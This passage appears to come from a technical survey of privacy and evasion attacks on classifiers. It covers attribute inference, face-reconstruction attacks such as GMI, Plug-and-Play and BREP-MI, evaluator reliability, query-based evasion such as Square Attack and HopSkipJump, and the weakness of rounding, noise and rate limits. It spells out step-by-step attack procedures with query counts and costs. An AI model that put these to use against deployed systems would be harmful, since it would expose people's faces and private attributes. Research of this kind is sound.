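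The best score-access attack multiplied the model's confidence by the imputed probability of each value. It beat imputation alone by 1 to 5 percentage points. Jayaraman and Evans treat the two results as similar, but results varied by less than one point between runs, so the 5-point gain on gender was probably real.

They argued that average accuracy is a poor measure of harm because the sensitive value is often rare. In their main experiments, the attacker picked the 100 people, out of 10,000 in the training data, most likely to have a particular value. That value was Hispanic ethnicity in the Texas data (28% of records) and Asian race in the census data (6%). The table shows the share of these picks that were correct, by how many complete records from the same population the attacker already had.

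| Data and method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, imputation alone | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Texas, score access and imputation | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Texas, white-box access and imputation | 64% | 51% | 50% |
| Census, imputation alone | 91% | 25% | 55% |
| Census, score access and imputation | 89% | 27% | 60% |
| Census, white-box access and imputation | 87% | 85% | 73% |

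Without imputation, the score-access attack did no better than chance. Combining it with imputation helped a little when the attacker had few records, but the gains were mostly within the margin of error.

White-box access was the exception. Jayaraman and Evans looked for neurons in the target model that responded more strongly to records with the sensitive value. Their attacker starts with some complete records, sets the attribute to the sensitive value in all of them, and runs them through the model. The attacker then finds the ten neurons whose activity best separates the records that originally had the value from those that did not, and scores each new person by the activity of these neurons.

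An attacker with 5,000 records of their own gained nothing significant from white-box access. With 50 records, white-box access doubled the share of correct picks in the Texas data. The comparison somewhat overstates the attack's advantage, because the imputation baseline was weak when data was scarce. The baseline fell below chance with 50 records in the Texas data, and it did worse with 500 records than with 50 in the census data. A better imputation method might narrow the gap.

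Even with 5,000 records, the attack identified some people whom imputation missed. In the Texas data, an average of 76 people per run had a low imputed probability of being Hispanic but a very high white-box score, and about 39 of them were Hispanic. When Jayaraman and Evans removed those 39 from the training data and retrained the model, about 23 of them remained exposed and about 11 other people became exposed. The neurons evidently reflected a pattern in the population, so removing people's records did not protect most of those at risk.

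### Whether a general pattern can breach someone's privacy

Researchers disagree about whether an inference counts as a privacy breach if it works equally well on people whose data was not used. A keynote presentation, *Differential Privacy and Data Analysis*, gives the standard example against counting it as one. An insurer knows that Alice smokes. A study finds that smoking and lung cancer are correlated, and the insurer raises her premium. The study harms Alice, but it would have done so even if she had not taken part, and research is meant to find such correlations. On this view, an analysis is private if it reveals almost nothing about Alice beyond what the same analysis would have revealed without her data. Experts on differential privacy and cryptography defended the same principle in a dispute over the 2020 US census, in a response titled *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*.

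Jayaraman and Evans cite the computer scientist Graham Cormode for the opposing view, that a model poses a privacy risk if it helps an attacker infer someone's personal information more accurately, whether or not that person's record was in the training data. The person harmed has no reason to care how the attacker inferred the information. Jayaraman and Evans themselves say the risk depends on what is already public. If attackers can get the population data elsewhere, releasing the model adds no risk, but a model trained on private hospital records may reveal correlations that outsiders could not have found.

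In the warfarin results, the attack's measured advantage depends heavily on the baseline. The attack predicted a patient's VKORC1 variant up to 22 percentage points more accurately than guessing the most common variant, but only 3 or 4 points more accurately for patients in the training data than for patients outside it.

The smoking example is persuasive because the correlation is useful to everyone and soon becomes common knowledge. It is less persuasive when applied to a company that sells access to a model trained on confidential records, since the company could have restricted access or left out the sensitive attribute. But the broader definition, as Yeom and colleagues point out, counts a model as leakier simply for being more accurate, even when it is equally accurate for everyone. A good medical model would therefore nearly always count as a breach.

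The risks described by the two definitions also need different remedies. Someone worried about memorization can withhold their record, and a developer can train with differential privacy, which limits the advantage that Yeom and colleagues define. Neither step stops an attacker from applying a general pattern to that person. Only the developer can reduce that risk, by limiting who can use the model or what it discloses.

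## Reconstructing what a model learned about a class

An attacker can infer a genetic marker by trying every possible value, but there are far too many possible face images to try each one. Class reconstruction therefore relies on gradients, as most evasion attacks do.

### Searching over pixels

In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues reconstructed faces from nothing but a face-recognition model and a name. Their attack minimizes a cost, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in that name:

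1. Start with every pixel at zero, which gives a black image.
2. Compute the gradient of the cost with respect to the pixels.
3. Move each pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the cost.
4. If necessary, remove noise from the image and sharpen it.
5. Repeat up to 5,000 times, stopping early if the cost stops falling, and return the image with the lowest cost.

The three models attacked were each trained on seven black-and-white photos of each of 40 people. Online workers then compared a reconstruction with five photos and picked the matching person or answered that nobody matched. For the simplest model, which had no hidden layers, about 75% of the answers were correct, compared with 17% for guessing. Such a model has one weight per pixel for each person, so its gradient resembles a rough template of the face. A model with one hidden layer produced only a faint outline, and a model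 with two produced a blur, although both recognised people more accurately than the simplest one.

The method failed completely on deeper networks. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, tried it on three deep networks trained to recognise 1,000 people. The attacked networks assigned the resulting images to the right person, so the search had met its objective, but a separate classifier recognised the right person in 0% of them.

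Almost all combinations of pixel values look like noise, and photos of faces are a tiny fraction of the rest. Training a network to label face photos leaves its outputs for other images largely unconstrained. Many meaningless images therefore score highly for any given person, and a search that starts from a blank image can easily end at one of them.

### Searching over a generator's vectors

Zhang and colleagues solved this by searching only among images that a generator can produce. Their attack, generative model inversion (GMI), has two stages.

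In the first stage, the attacker collects public face photos, which need not show the target person or be labelled with names, and trains two networks on them. The generator G turns a random vector w into an image. The discriminator D scores how real an image looks, and G is trained to produce images that score well. GMI also rewards G when different vectors produce images that the target model responds to differently. Without this second reward, the target model might respond to all the generated faces in much the same way, and its outputs could not guide the search.

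In the second stage, the attacker looks for the vector that minimizes

−log P(y | G(w)) − λ · D(G(w))

This is the general inversion objective given earlier, with the discriminator's score as the prior term. Zhang and colleagues gave the first term 100 times the weight of the second, which corresponds to a λ of 0.01. They ran the search for 1,500 steps from each of five random vectors and kept the result with the highest confidence.

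The separate classifier now recognised the right person in 28%, 44% and 46% of reconstructions from the three networks. As a control, the researchers generated faces from the public data alone. These looked realistic, but the classifier recognised the right person in 0% of them, so the identifying detail in the reconstructions must have come from the target model.

Some attackers also have a damaged photo of the target. When the middle of the face was masked, GMI succeeded 78% to 82% of the time, compared with 34% for restoring the photo using only public faces. When the photo was blurred, GMI succeeded 43% to 51% of the time, compared with 6% using only public faces.

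The kind of public data mattered more than the amount. Using a tenth as much data lowered the attack's success rate by at most 7 percentage points, but switching to a different collection of celebrity photos lowered it by 21 to 30. Rotating and cropping those photos into a standard position reduced the drop to between 7 and 15 points.

### Why the generator helps

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* explains the generator's effect geometrically. The images that a generator can produce form a manifold, a smooth surface within the much larger space of all possible images. By the chain rule, the gradient for the vector is

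∇_w L = Jᵀ ∇ₓL

where ∇ₓL is the gradient for the pixels and J records how each pixel changes with each number in the vector. A small step of size η then changes the image by approximately −η · J Jᵀ ∇ₓL. Multiplying by J Jᵀ removes every part of the pixel gradient that points away from the surface.

Suppose images have two pixels and the generator can only produce images in which both are equal, so G(w) = (w, w). If the pixel gradient is (3, −1), a search over pixels would lower the first pixel and raise the second, which leads away from every plausible image. The gradient for w is 3 − 1 = 2, so a search over w lowers both pixels equally.

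The alignment score is the share of the gradient's length that lies along the surface. Here it is 1.41/3.16, or 0.45. For two ordinary face-recognition networks, the researchers measured average scores of about 0.15 and 0.18 on real photos, barely above the score of a random direction. So nearly all of the gradient that a pixel search follows is noise with respect to faces.

This suggests that a model with better-aligned gradients should leak more. To test the idea, the researchers retrained one of the networks to raise its alignment:

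| Alignment score | Accuracy on test photos | Reconstructions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.175 (ordinary training) | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

Leakage rose at first, even as the network became less accurate, and then fell sharply. The researchers attribute the fall to the lost accuracy. Since the rise was under three percentage points, alignment is probably only one of several influences on leakage.

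### Later attacks

GMI worked on small images and was much weaker when the generator's training photos differed in style from the target model's. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, addressed both problems with StyleGAN2, a published high-resolution generator that an attacker can download and use against any number of face models. Among other changes, they dropped the discriminator from the search because it pulled results towards the generator's own training photos.

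**A different loss.** With the usual loss, −log P, the slope with respect to the chosen person's logit is P − 1. That is −0.5 at a confidence of 0.5 but only −0.01 at a confidence of 0.99. The search almost stops once the target model is confident, whether or not the face is a good likeness. Struppek and colleagues used the Poincaré distance instead:

arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

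Here u is the list of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, and v has 0.9999 at the chosen person's position and zeros elsewhere. The slope of this loss stays large at high confidence.

At each step, the attack randomly crops the image before passing it to the target model. The search therefore favours faces that score well across many different crops, just as expectation over transformation favours physical evasion attacks that work across many transformations.

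In the attack by Struppek and colleagues, the attacker generates 2,000 random faces and starts from the 200 that the target model rates highest for the chosen person. After the search, the attacker randomly crops each result 100 times and keeps the 50 results with the highest average confidence across their crops. Struppek and colleagues reasoned that the model's confidence should hold up better under cropping for a true likeness than for an image that scored well by chance.

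The Plug-and-Play attack was tested on FaceScrub, photos of 530 actors and actresses, with a generator trained on FFHQ, 70,000 faces from the photo site Flickr. An independent classifier recognised the right person in 94.0% of the selected results. These were the best quarter of the attack's output, but a real attacker could make the same selection because it needs only the target model. Using the usual loss function lowered the figure to 76.0%, skipping the final selection lowered it to 80.5%, and leaving out the random crops lowered it by less than two points. In a direct comparison on another network, the classifier recognised 88.5% of Plug-and-Play's results and 13.1% of GMI's.

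Other attacks changed the generator or the part of it that the attacker searches. *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023), or PLG-MI, uses the target model to label public photos and trains a generator that takes a label as well as a vector. The attacker can then limit the search to faces the model already associates with the chosen person. In IF-GMI (2024), as Ho and colleagues describe it, the attacker adjusts the values passed between the generator's layers as well as the initial vector, which allows faces that no vector alone would produce. In their tests on one FaceScrub network, the standard score rose from 91.4% with Plug-and-Play to 95.9% with IF-GMI.

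The 2025 manifold study improved the gradient by averaging it over 50 slightly different copies of the image at each step, which tends to cancel out noise and leave the consistent part. Copies made by cropping, flipping and rotating worked better than copies with added noise. These copies raised Plug-and-Play's score by 5 to 13 points across six combinations of network and data set, but the attack took 1.6 to 3.1 times as long.

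In 2026, Smith and colleagues modified the standard Plug-and-Play attack. They took the larger steps described earlier and returned to the usual loss, or used a variant with a target confidence slightly above 1. This variant still has a slope of about −0.05 at a confidence of 1, so the search never stalls completely. With both changes, the score on an undefended FaceScrub network rose from 82.3% to 96.9%, and on CelebA, a larger celebrity collection, from 45.9% to 69.5%. The usual loss had looked worse in a 2022 test that did not include the larger steps.

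Small differences between papers' results mean little. For Plug-and-Play against the same network design trained on FaceScrub, Struppek and colleagues report 92.7%, Ho and colleagues 86.8%, and Smith and colleagues 82.3%.

### What the attacker recovers

Even a successful reconstruction is usually a likeness rather than a particular training photo. Struppek and colleagues compare the attacker to a sketch artist who draws from what the model has learned. Their generator adds hair, clothing and a background that the cropped training photos did not show, so it could hardly reproduce one of them.

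The likeness may also be incomplete. To tell one person from the others, a model only needs a combination of features that nobody else in the training data has. If glasses and a beard are enough, it may learn little about the person's nose, and the generator will fill in a typical one.

A model that recognises someone better should nevertheless reveal more about them. Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for an ideal attacker, who knows how common every possible face x is and combines this with the model's answers by Bayes' rule. The gap between the attacker's picture of person y and the truth (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is then

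gap = constant − average of log[P(y | x) / P(y)]

The average is over real images of the person, P(y) is the model's average confidence in y over all faces, and the constant does not depend on the model. The gap therefore shrinks as the model's confidence on the person's real photos rises relative to P(y). A real attacker finds a few high-scoring images instead of weighing every possible face, but in the experiments more predictive models still generally leaked more.

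This seems to conflict with the finding of Yeom and colleagues that overfitting increases the risk, since an overfitted model predicts new data less well. But the two results measure different things. Yeom and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the general pattern and ask what the model adds about particular training records. In class reconstruction, the attacker wants the general pattern of someone's face.

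Recovering actual training examples usually requires a different kind of access or special conditions. Wen and colleagues describe attacks on systems that share gradients during training, in which the attacker adjusts a dummy input until its gradient matches the shared one. They also cite a proof that, for some networks trained on two classes, the trained parameters are a weighted sum with one term per training example. An attacker can use this to recover the examples, but the proof relies on assumptions about the network's design and training.

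### How researchers score a reconstruction

The scores above are attack accuracies, meaning the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier, the evaluator, assigns to the targeted person. Zhang and colleagues introduced this measure because earlier researchers had mostly judged results by eye, and comparing pixels would penalise a good likeness seen from a different angle. They required a separate classifier because a reconstruction may contain meaningless patterns that only the target model responds to. Their evaluator recognised 96% of real photos of the same people.

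The evaluator normally learns the same task as the target model, from photos of the same people. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained this way, so a failed reconstruction could fool both models.

Ho and colleagues tested for this in 2025 by running Plug-and-Play against a FaceScrub network and using Google's multimodal model Gemini to pick out the reconstructions that did not look like the targeted person. For comparison, they took the same number of random FFHQ photos and assigned each one to a random FaceScrub identity. A standard evaluator, an Inception-v3 network, classified 89.04% of the failed reconstructions as the targeted person and 0.94% of the random faces as their assigned identity. For a second evaluator with a different design, the rates were 73.95% and 0.22%.

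Their explanation is that these false positives are the Type I adversarial examples described earlier. Let T be the target model, x a real photo of person y, r the failed reconstruction and O an ideal judge of identity. Then

T(r) = T(x) = y, but O(r) ≠ O(x)

This meets the definition of a Type I example, but so would any wrong face that the target model accepts, including an ordinary lookalike. The evidence for shared weaknesses therefore has to come from the experiment, which leaves some room for doubt. The attacker had optimised the failed reconstructions to convince the target model, but nobody had chosen the random faces to resemble anyone. A fairer comparison would use natural faces that the target model mistakes for the targeted person. Some failed reconstructions may also contain real but partial information, such as the targeted person's eyebrows on an otherwise wrong face.

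### Rescoring the attacks

Ho and colleagues proposed replacing the evaluator with Gemini. They show Gemini each reconstruction with four real photos of the targeted person and ask whether the images show the same person. They used Gemini to rescore 27 attack set-ups, including four on defended models. On undefended models, the evaluator had accepted between 41% and 99% of the reconstructions that Gemini rejected. No attack succeeded much more than 80% of the time as judged by Gemini, although several had attack accuracies above 90% under the evaluator.

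The table shows seven of the set-ups and includes two further attacks. KEDMI (2021) trains its generator with the target model's labels, and LOMMA (2023) uses additional models during the search to avoid overfitting to a single model. MetFaces is a collection of 1,336 faces from works of art.

| Attack | Target model's training data | Generator's training data | Accepted by evaluator | Accepted by Gemini |
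|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEDMI | CelebA | CelebA (other people) | 73.1% | 69.5% |
| LOMMA | CelebA | CelebA (other people) | 90.1% | 79.9% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | CelebA (other people) | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% |
| Plug-and-Play | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% |

PLG-MI scored 26 points higher than KEDMI under the evaluator but only 4 points higher under Gemini, which also rated LOMMA above both. Much of the apparent progress on this target was therefore specific to the evaluator. IF-GMI, however, outperformed Plug-and-Play on both measures.

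The figures imply that Gemini accepts 284 of every 1,000 Plug-and-Play reconstructions and rejects 716. The evaluator accepts 268 of those 284 and 645 of those 716. These counts use the false-positive rate of 90.09% that Ho and colleagues report for the same set-up in their full comparison. About seven in ten of the attack's recorded successes are therefore faces that Gemini does not recognise as the right person.

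Gemini makes mistakes too. On real FaceScrub photos, it accepted 94% of matching pairs and 4% of mismatched ones. To check it on reconstructions, Ho and colleagues had four people judge each of 300 images and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the reconstructions people had accepted, but also 23% of those they had rejected. The test left out the images people disagreed on most, so the error rate on all reconstructions may be higher.

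An error of that size matters when most reconstructions fail. If Gemini wrongly accepted 23% of failures in the Plug-and-Play set-up, the true success rate would be about 8% instead of 28%. But the error rate must vary between set-ups, because Gemini accepted only 1.6% of all the reconstructions made with the art-based generator. It may have rejected some of those more for their painted style than for the face. Results also varied with the wording of the question, averaging 29.2% across three versions with a standard deviation of 3.2 points.

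In a separate comparison with people's answers, the old evaluator had a false-positive rate of 44%, and Gemini had a rate of 15%. The old evaluator's rate is still too high for it to be reliable, but it is about half the rate measured for Plug-and-Play against Gemini's labels. The mix of attacks in the human sample may explain part of the difference.

*An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* instead trains its evaluator on data that the target model never saw and adds models that describe the images in words. Smith and colleagues found that the way an evaluator is trained can also change the score for identical images.

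The best way to score a reconstruction depends on the attacker's goal. Someone trying to identify a stranger needs a face that people recognise, and Gemini's answers measure that better than the usual evaluator does. An attacker trying to get past another company's face-recognition system needs only an image that the system accepts. Neither score directly measures whether it would, because Gemini rates visual likeness and the usual evaluator was trained on the same photos as the target model.

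## Attacking through a query interface, and the limits of restricting it

Most of the evasion and reconstruction attacks described so far compute gradients from the target model's parameters. Someone who only has an account with a prediction service can't do that and has to use repeated queries instead. The provider can respond by giving less informative answers, limiting or charging for queries, or watching for suspicious query patterns.

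### Evasion with scores

The simplest substitute for a gradient is the estimate described earlier, which changes one value at a time:

slopeᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here h is the size of the change, eᵢ picks out pixel value i, and the attacker calculates the loss L from the returned scores. Methods like this, which use a function's values but not its derivatives, are called zeroth-order. A full gradient takes two queries per pixel value, which is 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels. PGD would need a new gradient at every step.

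Later attacks, such as NES (natural evolution strategies), save queries by changing all the pixels at once in a random direction u and averaging over many directions:

gradient ≈ average of u · [L(x + h·u) − L(x − h·u)] / 2h

Directions that raise the loss a lot get a large weight, so the average leans towards the true gradient. This estimate is noisier than a full calculation but needs far fewer queries.

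Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, did without gradient estimates altogether. Their attack is a random search:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour by the whole perturbation budget.
2. Pick a square at a random position and, for each colour, change the whole square to either the top or the bottom of the allowed range.
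3. Query the model. Keep the change if it narrows the gap between the correct label's score and the next highest, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the label changes.

They tested it on ResNet-50, an undefended ImageNet network, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13 of the 255 levels). The attack succeeded on every image, using an average of 73 queries and a median of 11. Bandits, an earlier attack that estimates gradients, averaged 727 queries and failed on 1.4% of images. Squares work well because the filters in an image network's first layer respond to small patches. When the researchers changed scattered pixels instead, the average rose to 339 queries.

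The Square Attack only compares scores, so it also works on models whose gradients are misleading. On an MNIST network trained to resist L∞ attacks, gradient-based PGD with 100 random starts reduced accuracy to 36.0% at an L2 distance of 2.5, while the Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. The Square Attack is now one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

### Inversion with scores

An inversion attacker can search over a generator's input vector, which may have only 512 numbers, but has no starting image close to the goal. Earlier score-access attacks therefore needed many queries. RLBMI, which uses reinforcement learning, sends 80,000 queries for each person. A version of the Mirror attack sends 100,000 queries that are shared across all targets, plus 20,000 for each person.

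Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, reduced this to 2,500 shared queries and 1,000 per person. Their attack, SMILE, works as follows:

1. Generate 2,500 faces, send them to the target model and record the scores.
2. Train a surrogate, a local imitation of the target model, to give the same scores. It starts as a public face-recognition model, and the attacker retrains only its last layers.
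3. Run a white-box inversion attack on the surrogate.
4. Starting from the result, use 1,000 queries to the target model to search for a vector with a higher score.

The second step is difficult because generated faces are spread very unevenly over the people a model was trained to recognise. One target model covered 8,631 people, and 65.9% of them were not its top answer for any of 20,000 generated faces. SMILE compensates by giving more weight to people who seldom appear among the ten highest scores. Even so, one surrogate design recognised only 9% to 37% of the private photos, depending on the target model and the generator, but this was enough to give the final search a good starting point.

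Against a ResNet-50 network trained on those 8,631 people, the evaluator recognised 44% of SMILE's reconstructions with one generator and 69% with another. RLBMI scored 43% and 63%, so SMILE's main advantage was that it needed fewer queries. The Plug-and-Play attack, which had white-box access, scored 100% and 98%. Li, Zhang and colleagues noticed that some of RLBMI's results were badly distorted faces that the evaluator still accepted with high confidence. Ho and colleagues measured this same weakness in the scoring method.

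### Evasion with labels only

An attacker who sees only the predicted label learns most at the decision boundary, the surface where that label changes. The Boundary Attack, an early label-only method, took random steps along this surface towards the original image and discarded any step that restored the correct label.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found a use for the unsuccessful queries too. Their attack repeats four steps, starting from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as the original with heavy noise added:

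1. Search between this image and the original for the boundary, by testing the midpoint and keeping the half in which the label changes.
2. Query many small random changes around the boundary point and use the labels to estimate the gradient's direction.
3. Step in that direction, into the region of the wrong label. If the step restores the correct label, halve it and try again.
4. Return to step 1 with the new image.

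The estimate in step 2 is

direction ≈ (1/B) · Σ φ(x + r·u_b) · u_b

The sum runs over B random directions u_b of length 1, and r is a small distance. φ is +1 if the model gives the wrong label the attacker wants and −1 otherwise. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved that, at the boundary, the direction of the expected estimate approaches that of the true gradient as r shrinks to zero.

The earlier two-feature model, with score 2x₁ + x₂ − 4, shows how quickly this works. The original input, (1, 1), is a "no match", and the attacker knows that (1, 3) is a "match". The attacker first searches between these points and finds the boundary at (1, 2), then tries eight evenly spaced directions around it. Four give "match", and the average of those four directions points 2.4 units along x₁ for every unit along x₂, close to the true ratio of 2 to 1. After taking a step of length 1 in that average direction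 and searching back towards the original, the attacker reaches (1.29, 1.43). The distance from the original has fallen from 1 to 0.51, and the minimum possible is 0.45.

Real images have many more dimensions, and attacking them takes more queries. The table shows the median L2 distance between the original and altered images for ResNets.

| Data set and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
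|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, a chosen label | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, a chosen label | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match the distance of 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner achieved for a chosen label with white-box access. The NIST taxonomy's figure of typically under 1,000 queries is therefore realistic for an attacker who will accept any wrong label. On ImageNet, a distance of 9.75 is an average change of about 6 levels per pixel value. For a chosen label, the change after 1,000 queries is still about 47 levels, which is easy to see.

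### Inversion with labels only

Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, used much the same estimate to move in the opposite direction. Their attack, BREP-MI, assumes that the most typical image of a person lies deep inside the region that the model labels with that person's name. It looks for the point farthest from the boundary:

1. Draw random generator vectors until the model labels one of the resulting images with the target's name. Call this vector w.
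2. Choose 32 random points at a distance R from w, starting with R = 2, and query the model with the image for each.
3. If some of the images get another name, average the directions that led to them and move w the opposite way. If the new w loses the target's name, undo the move.
4. If all 32 get the target's name, save w and multiply R by 1.3.
5. Repeat from step 2. Stop after 1,000 rounds without success at the same radius, and return the last saved vector.

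The estimator for step 3 is

direction ≈ (1/N) · Σ Φ(w + R·uₙ) · uₙ

where N is 32, and Φ is 0 for the target's name and −1 for any other. If φ is +1 for the target's name and −1 otherwise, as in HopSkipJump, then Φ = (φ − 1)/2. Random directions average to zero, so subtracting a constant from every answer doesn't change the expected direction. Both estimators therefore point the same way on average, and the attacks differ in where they use them. HopSkipJump makes tiny changes at the boundary and then heads back towards the original image. BREP-MI starts inside the class, uses a sphere large enough to reach the boundary, and keeps moving away from it.

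In the two-feature model, suppose the attacker starts from the "match" at (2, 1.5) and tests eight points evenly spaced around it at distance R = 1. Two are "no match", and the direction opposite their average again moves the first feature 2.4 units for every unit of the second. But this model's "match" region has no centre to settle in, so the attack would continue to the edge of the allowed range. In a face model, other people's regions and the generator's limits restrict how far the attack can move.

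Kahla and colleagues proved a result for linear models. Let M(w) be the amount by which the target's score exceeds the next highest, d the number of dimensions and θ the angle between the expected estimate and the gradient of M. Then

cos θ ≥ 1 − O( M(w)² (d − 1)² / (R² ‖∇M(w)‖²) )

For a linear model, M(w)/‖∇M(w)‖ is the distance to the boundary, so the bound implies that the estimate lines up with the gradient as the radius becomes large compared with that distance. If there are only two labels, the directions that leave the class form a cap centred on the shortest path to the boundary. By symmetry, the expected estimate is then exactly right as soon as the sphere crosses the boundary. A larger radius still helps, because more of the 32 points fall outside the class and the estimate is less noisy.

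Deep networks have curved boundaries, and for them the bound gets worse again once the radius is too large. The experiments showed the same pattern. On a network trained on 1,000 people from CelebA, the evaluator recognised 23% of the images that had reached a radius of 2 and 80% at 12.55, but only 70% at 16.31. The attacker cannot tell which radius is best without real photos for comparison. However, few searches went past the best radius, and the attack scored 75.7% overall.

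On the same network, the white-box attacks GMI and KEDMI scored 32% and 82%, and a score-access attack scored 1.7%. The score-access attack was weak. Scores reveal at least as much as labels, since anyone with scores can ignore them and run BREP-MI on the labels alone. All these figures come from the usual kind of evaluator, which tends to overstate success.

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, took a different route and tried to recover the hidden scores. The attacker adds random noise to images of the target person and counts how often the model's label is wrong. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the error rate is μ, the distance to the boundary is approximately

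distance ≈ −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is now the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. An error rate of 16% means a distance of about one standard deviation. The attacker converts the distance into an estimated confidence and trains a network to turn confidences back into images. The method requires images of the same people, though profile photos will do. This is a much stronger assumption than that of Kahla and colleagues, whose auxiliary data showed only other people.

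A third approach, LOKT, trains a surrogate on the target model's labels and then runs a white-box attack on the surrogate, as *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* explains.

### What the queries buy

The query counts are not directly comparable, because an evasion attacker pays for each altered input and an inversion attacker pays for each person.

| Attack | Access | Queries | What they buy | Auxiliary data |
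|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Scores | 73 on average (ResNet-50) | One altered photo with any wrong label | None |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 1,000 to 20,000 | One altered image, closer to the original with more queries | None; one image with the wanted label if the attacker has chosen one |
| SMILE | Scores | 2,500 shared, plus 1,000 per person | A likeness of one person | A generator trained on a different face collection; a public face-recognition model |
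| BREP-MI | Labels | 10,000 to 16,000 per person | A likeness of one person | A generator, usually trained on other people from the same collection |

The BREP-MI figure is from Kahla and colleagues and is roughly 310 to 500 rounds of 32 queries. It seems to leave out the end of the search, since the published procedure stops only after 1,000 failed rounds, which would add 32,000 queries. An attacker with a limited number of queries could stop earlier.

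Auxiliary data also affects the results. Training the generator on FFHQ's Flickr photos instead of other CelebA faces lowered BREP-MI's score on the CelebA network from 75.7% to 46.0%. On PubFig83, a smaller dataset, switching to FFHQ raised the score from 66% to 80%. The original generator had been trained on photos of only 33 people, so FFHQ's variety outweighed the difference in style.

The number of people the model is trained to recognise can matter even more. BREP-MI can't begin until the model labels a randomly generated face as the target. When Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the model with 8,631 people, over half the names never appeared among the labels for 40,000 generated faces. They concluded that attacking every person was not feasible with labels alone, and looked instead for people who were easy to attack.

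Some people were more exposed than others whichever generator the attacker used. The researchers ranked people by how many of 2,500 generated faces the model assigned to them, and compared the top 300 for two generators. The lists shared 47 people, whereas two random lists would share about 10.

### Rounding, hiding and blurring the scores

A provider can round the scores to hide small differences. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues tested this on their simplest face model. With scores rounded to the nearest 0.05, their score-access attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and at 0.1 it produced no image.

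This result is for an attack that doesn't adapt to the rounding, though. In the two-feature model, raising x₁ from 1 to 1.1 raises the confidence from 0.27 to 0.31. Both round to 0.3, so the attacker sees no slope. But raising x₁ to 1.5 gives a confidence of 0.5, so the change is still visible after rounding. An attacker who knows about the rounding can therefore take larger steps, with some loss of precision.

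Rounding the scores also can't protect a model better than removing them altogether, provided the label stays the same. Attacks that need only labels still work, so rounding can at most force an attacker to do as much work as a label-only attack requires.

Evasion takes many more queries when the interface doesn't return scores. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with an L∞ budget of 0.05, the Square Attack, which uses scores, needed a median of 11 queries. HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted label, reached a median L∞ change of 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000. The tests used different images, but together they suggest that an attacker without scores needs about 100 times as many queries. That is still only a little over 1,000, which anyone with an account could easily send.

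For class reconstruction, the effect of hiding the scores depends on how many people the model covers. With 1,000 people or fewer, BREP-MI needs three to five times as many queries as SMILE for a single target, but still gets good results. With thousands of people, hiding the scores prevents existing attacks from reconstructing most of them with reasonable effort. Hiding the scores did almost nothing to prevent attribute inference in the census test by Mehnaz and colleagues.

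Honest users lose information too. Someone deciding whether to check a doubtful answer by hand needs the confidence score.

Adding random noise to the scores has a similar limit. Suppose a small change to the input raises a score by 0.04, and the provider adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The attacker learns very little from a single comparison, but averaging 50 answers on each side cuts the uncertainty in the difference to 0.02. The comparison then takes 100 queries instead of two. If the provider always gives the same noisy answer to the same input, the attacker can use slightly different inputs, as NES does anyway.

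Noise can affect label-only attacks only if it sometimes changes the top label, which makes the service less accurate. *Robust Privacy* (2026) proposes a more systematic approach that gives the same answer to all inputs within a certain distance of the query. It builds on randomized smoothing, which itself affects BREP-MI.

### Rate limits and prices

Ordinary rate limits are far too high to stop a single attack. Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, according to Chen, Jordan and Wainwright. At that rate, 1,000 queries for an evasion attack take 33 seconds, BREP-MI's 16,000 take about nine minutes, and RLBMI's 80,000 take about 44 minutes.

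Price is not much of an obstacle either. Li, Zhang and colleagues put commercial face recognition at $0.001 or more per call. At the lowest price, 1,000 queries cost about $1 and 16,000 about $16. Cost matters more to an attacker who wants to reconstruct many people. For 50 people, RLBMI would need 4 million queries, costing $4,000 at that price, while SMILE would need 52,500, costing about $53. A provider who set limits based on the older attacks would now be overestimating the protection they give.

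A much stricter limit, such as 1,000 queries a day, would make BREP-MI take 10 to 16 days. But it would also shut out many legitimate business customers, and an attacker with ten accounts could still finish in under two days. The delay also matters little to an inversion attacker, because a person's face will look much the same in two weeks.

### Watching for similar queries

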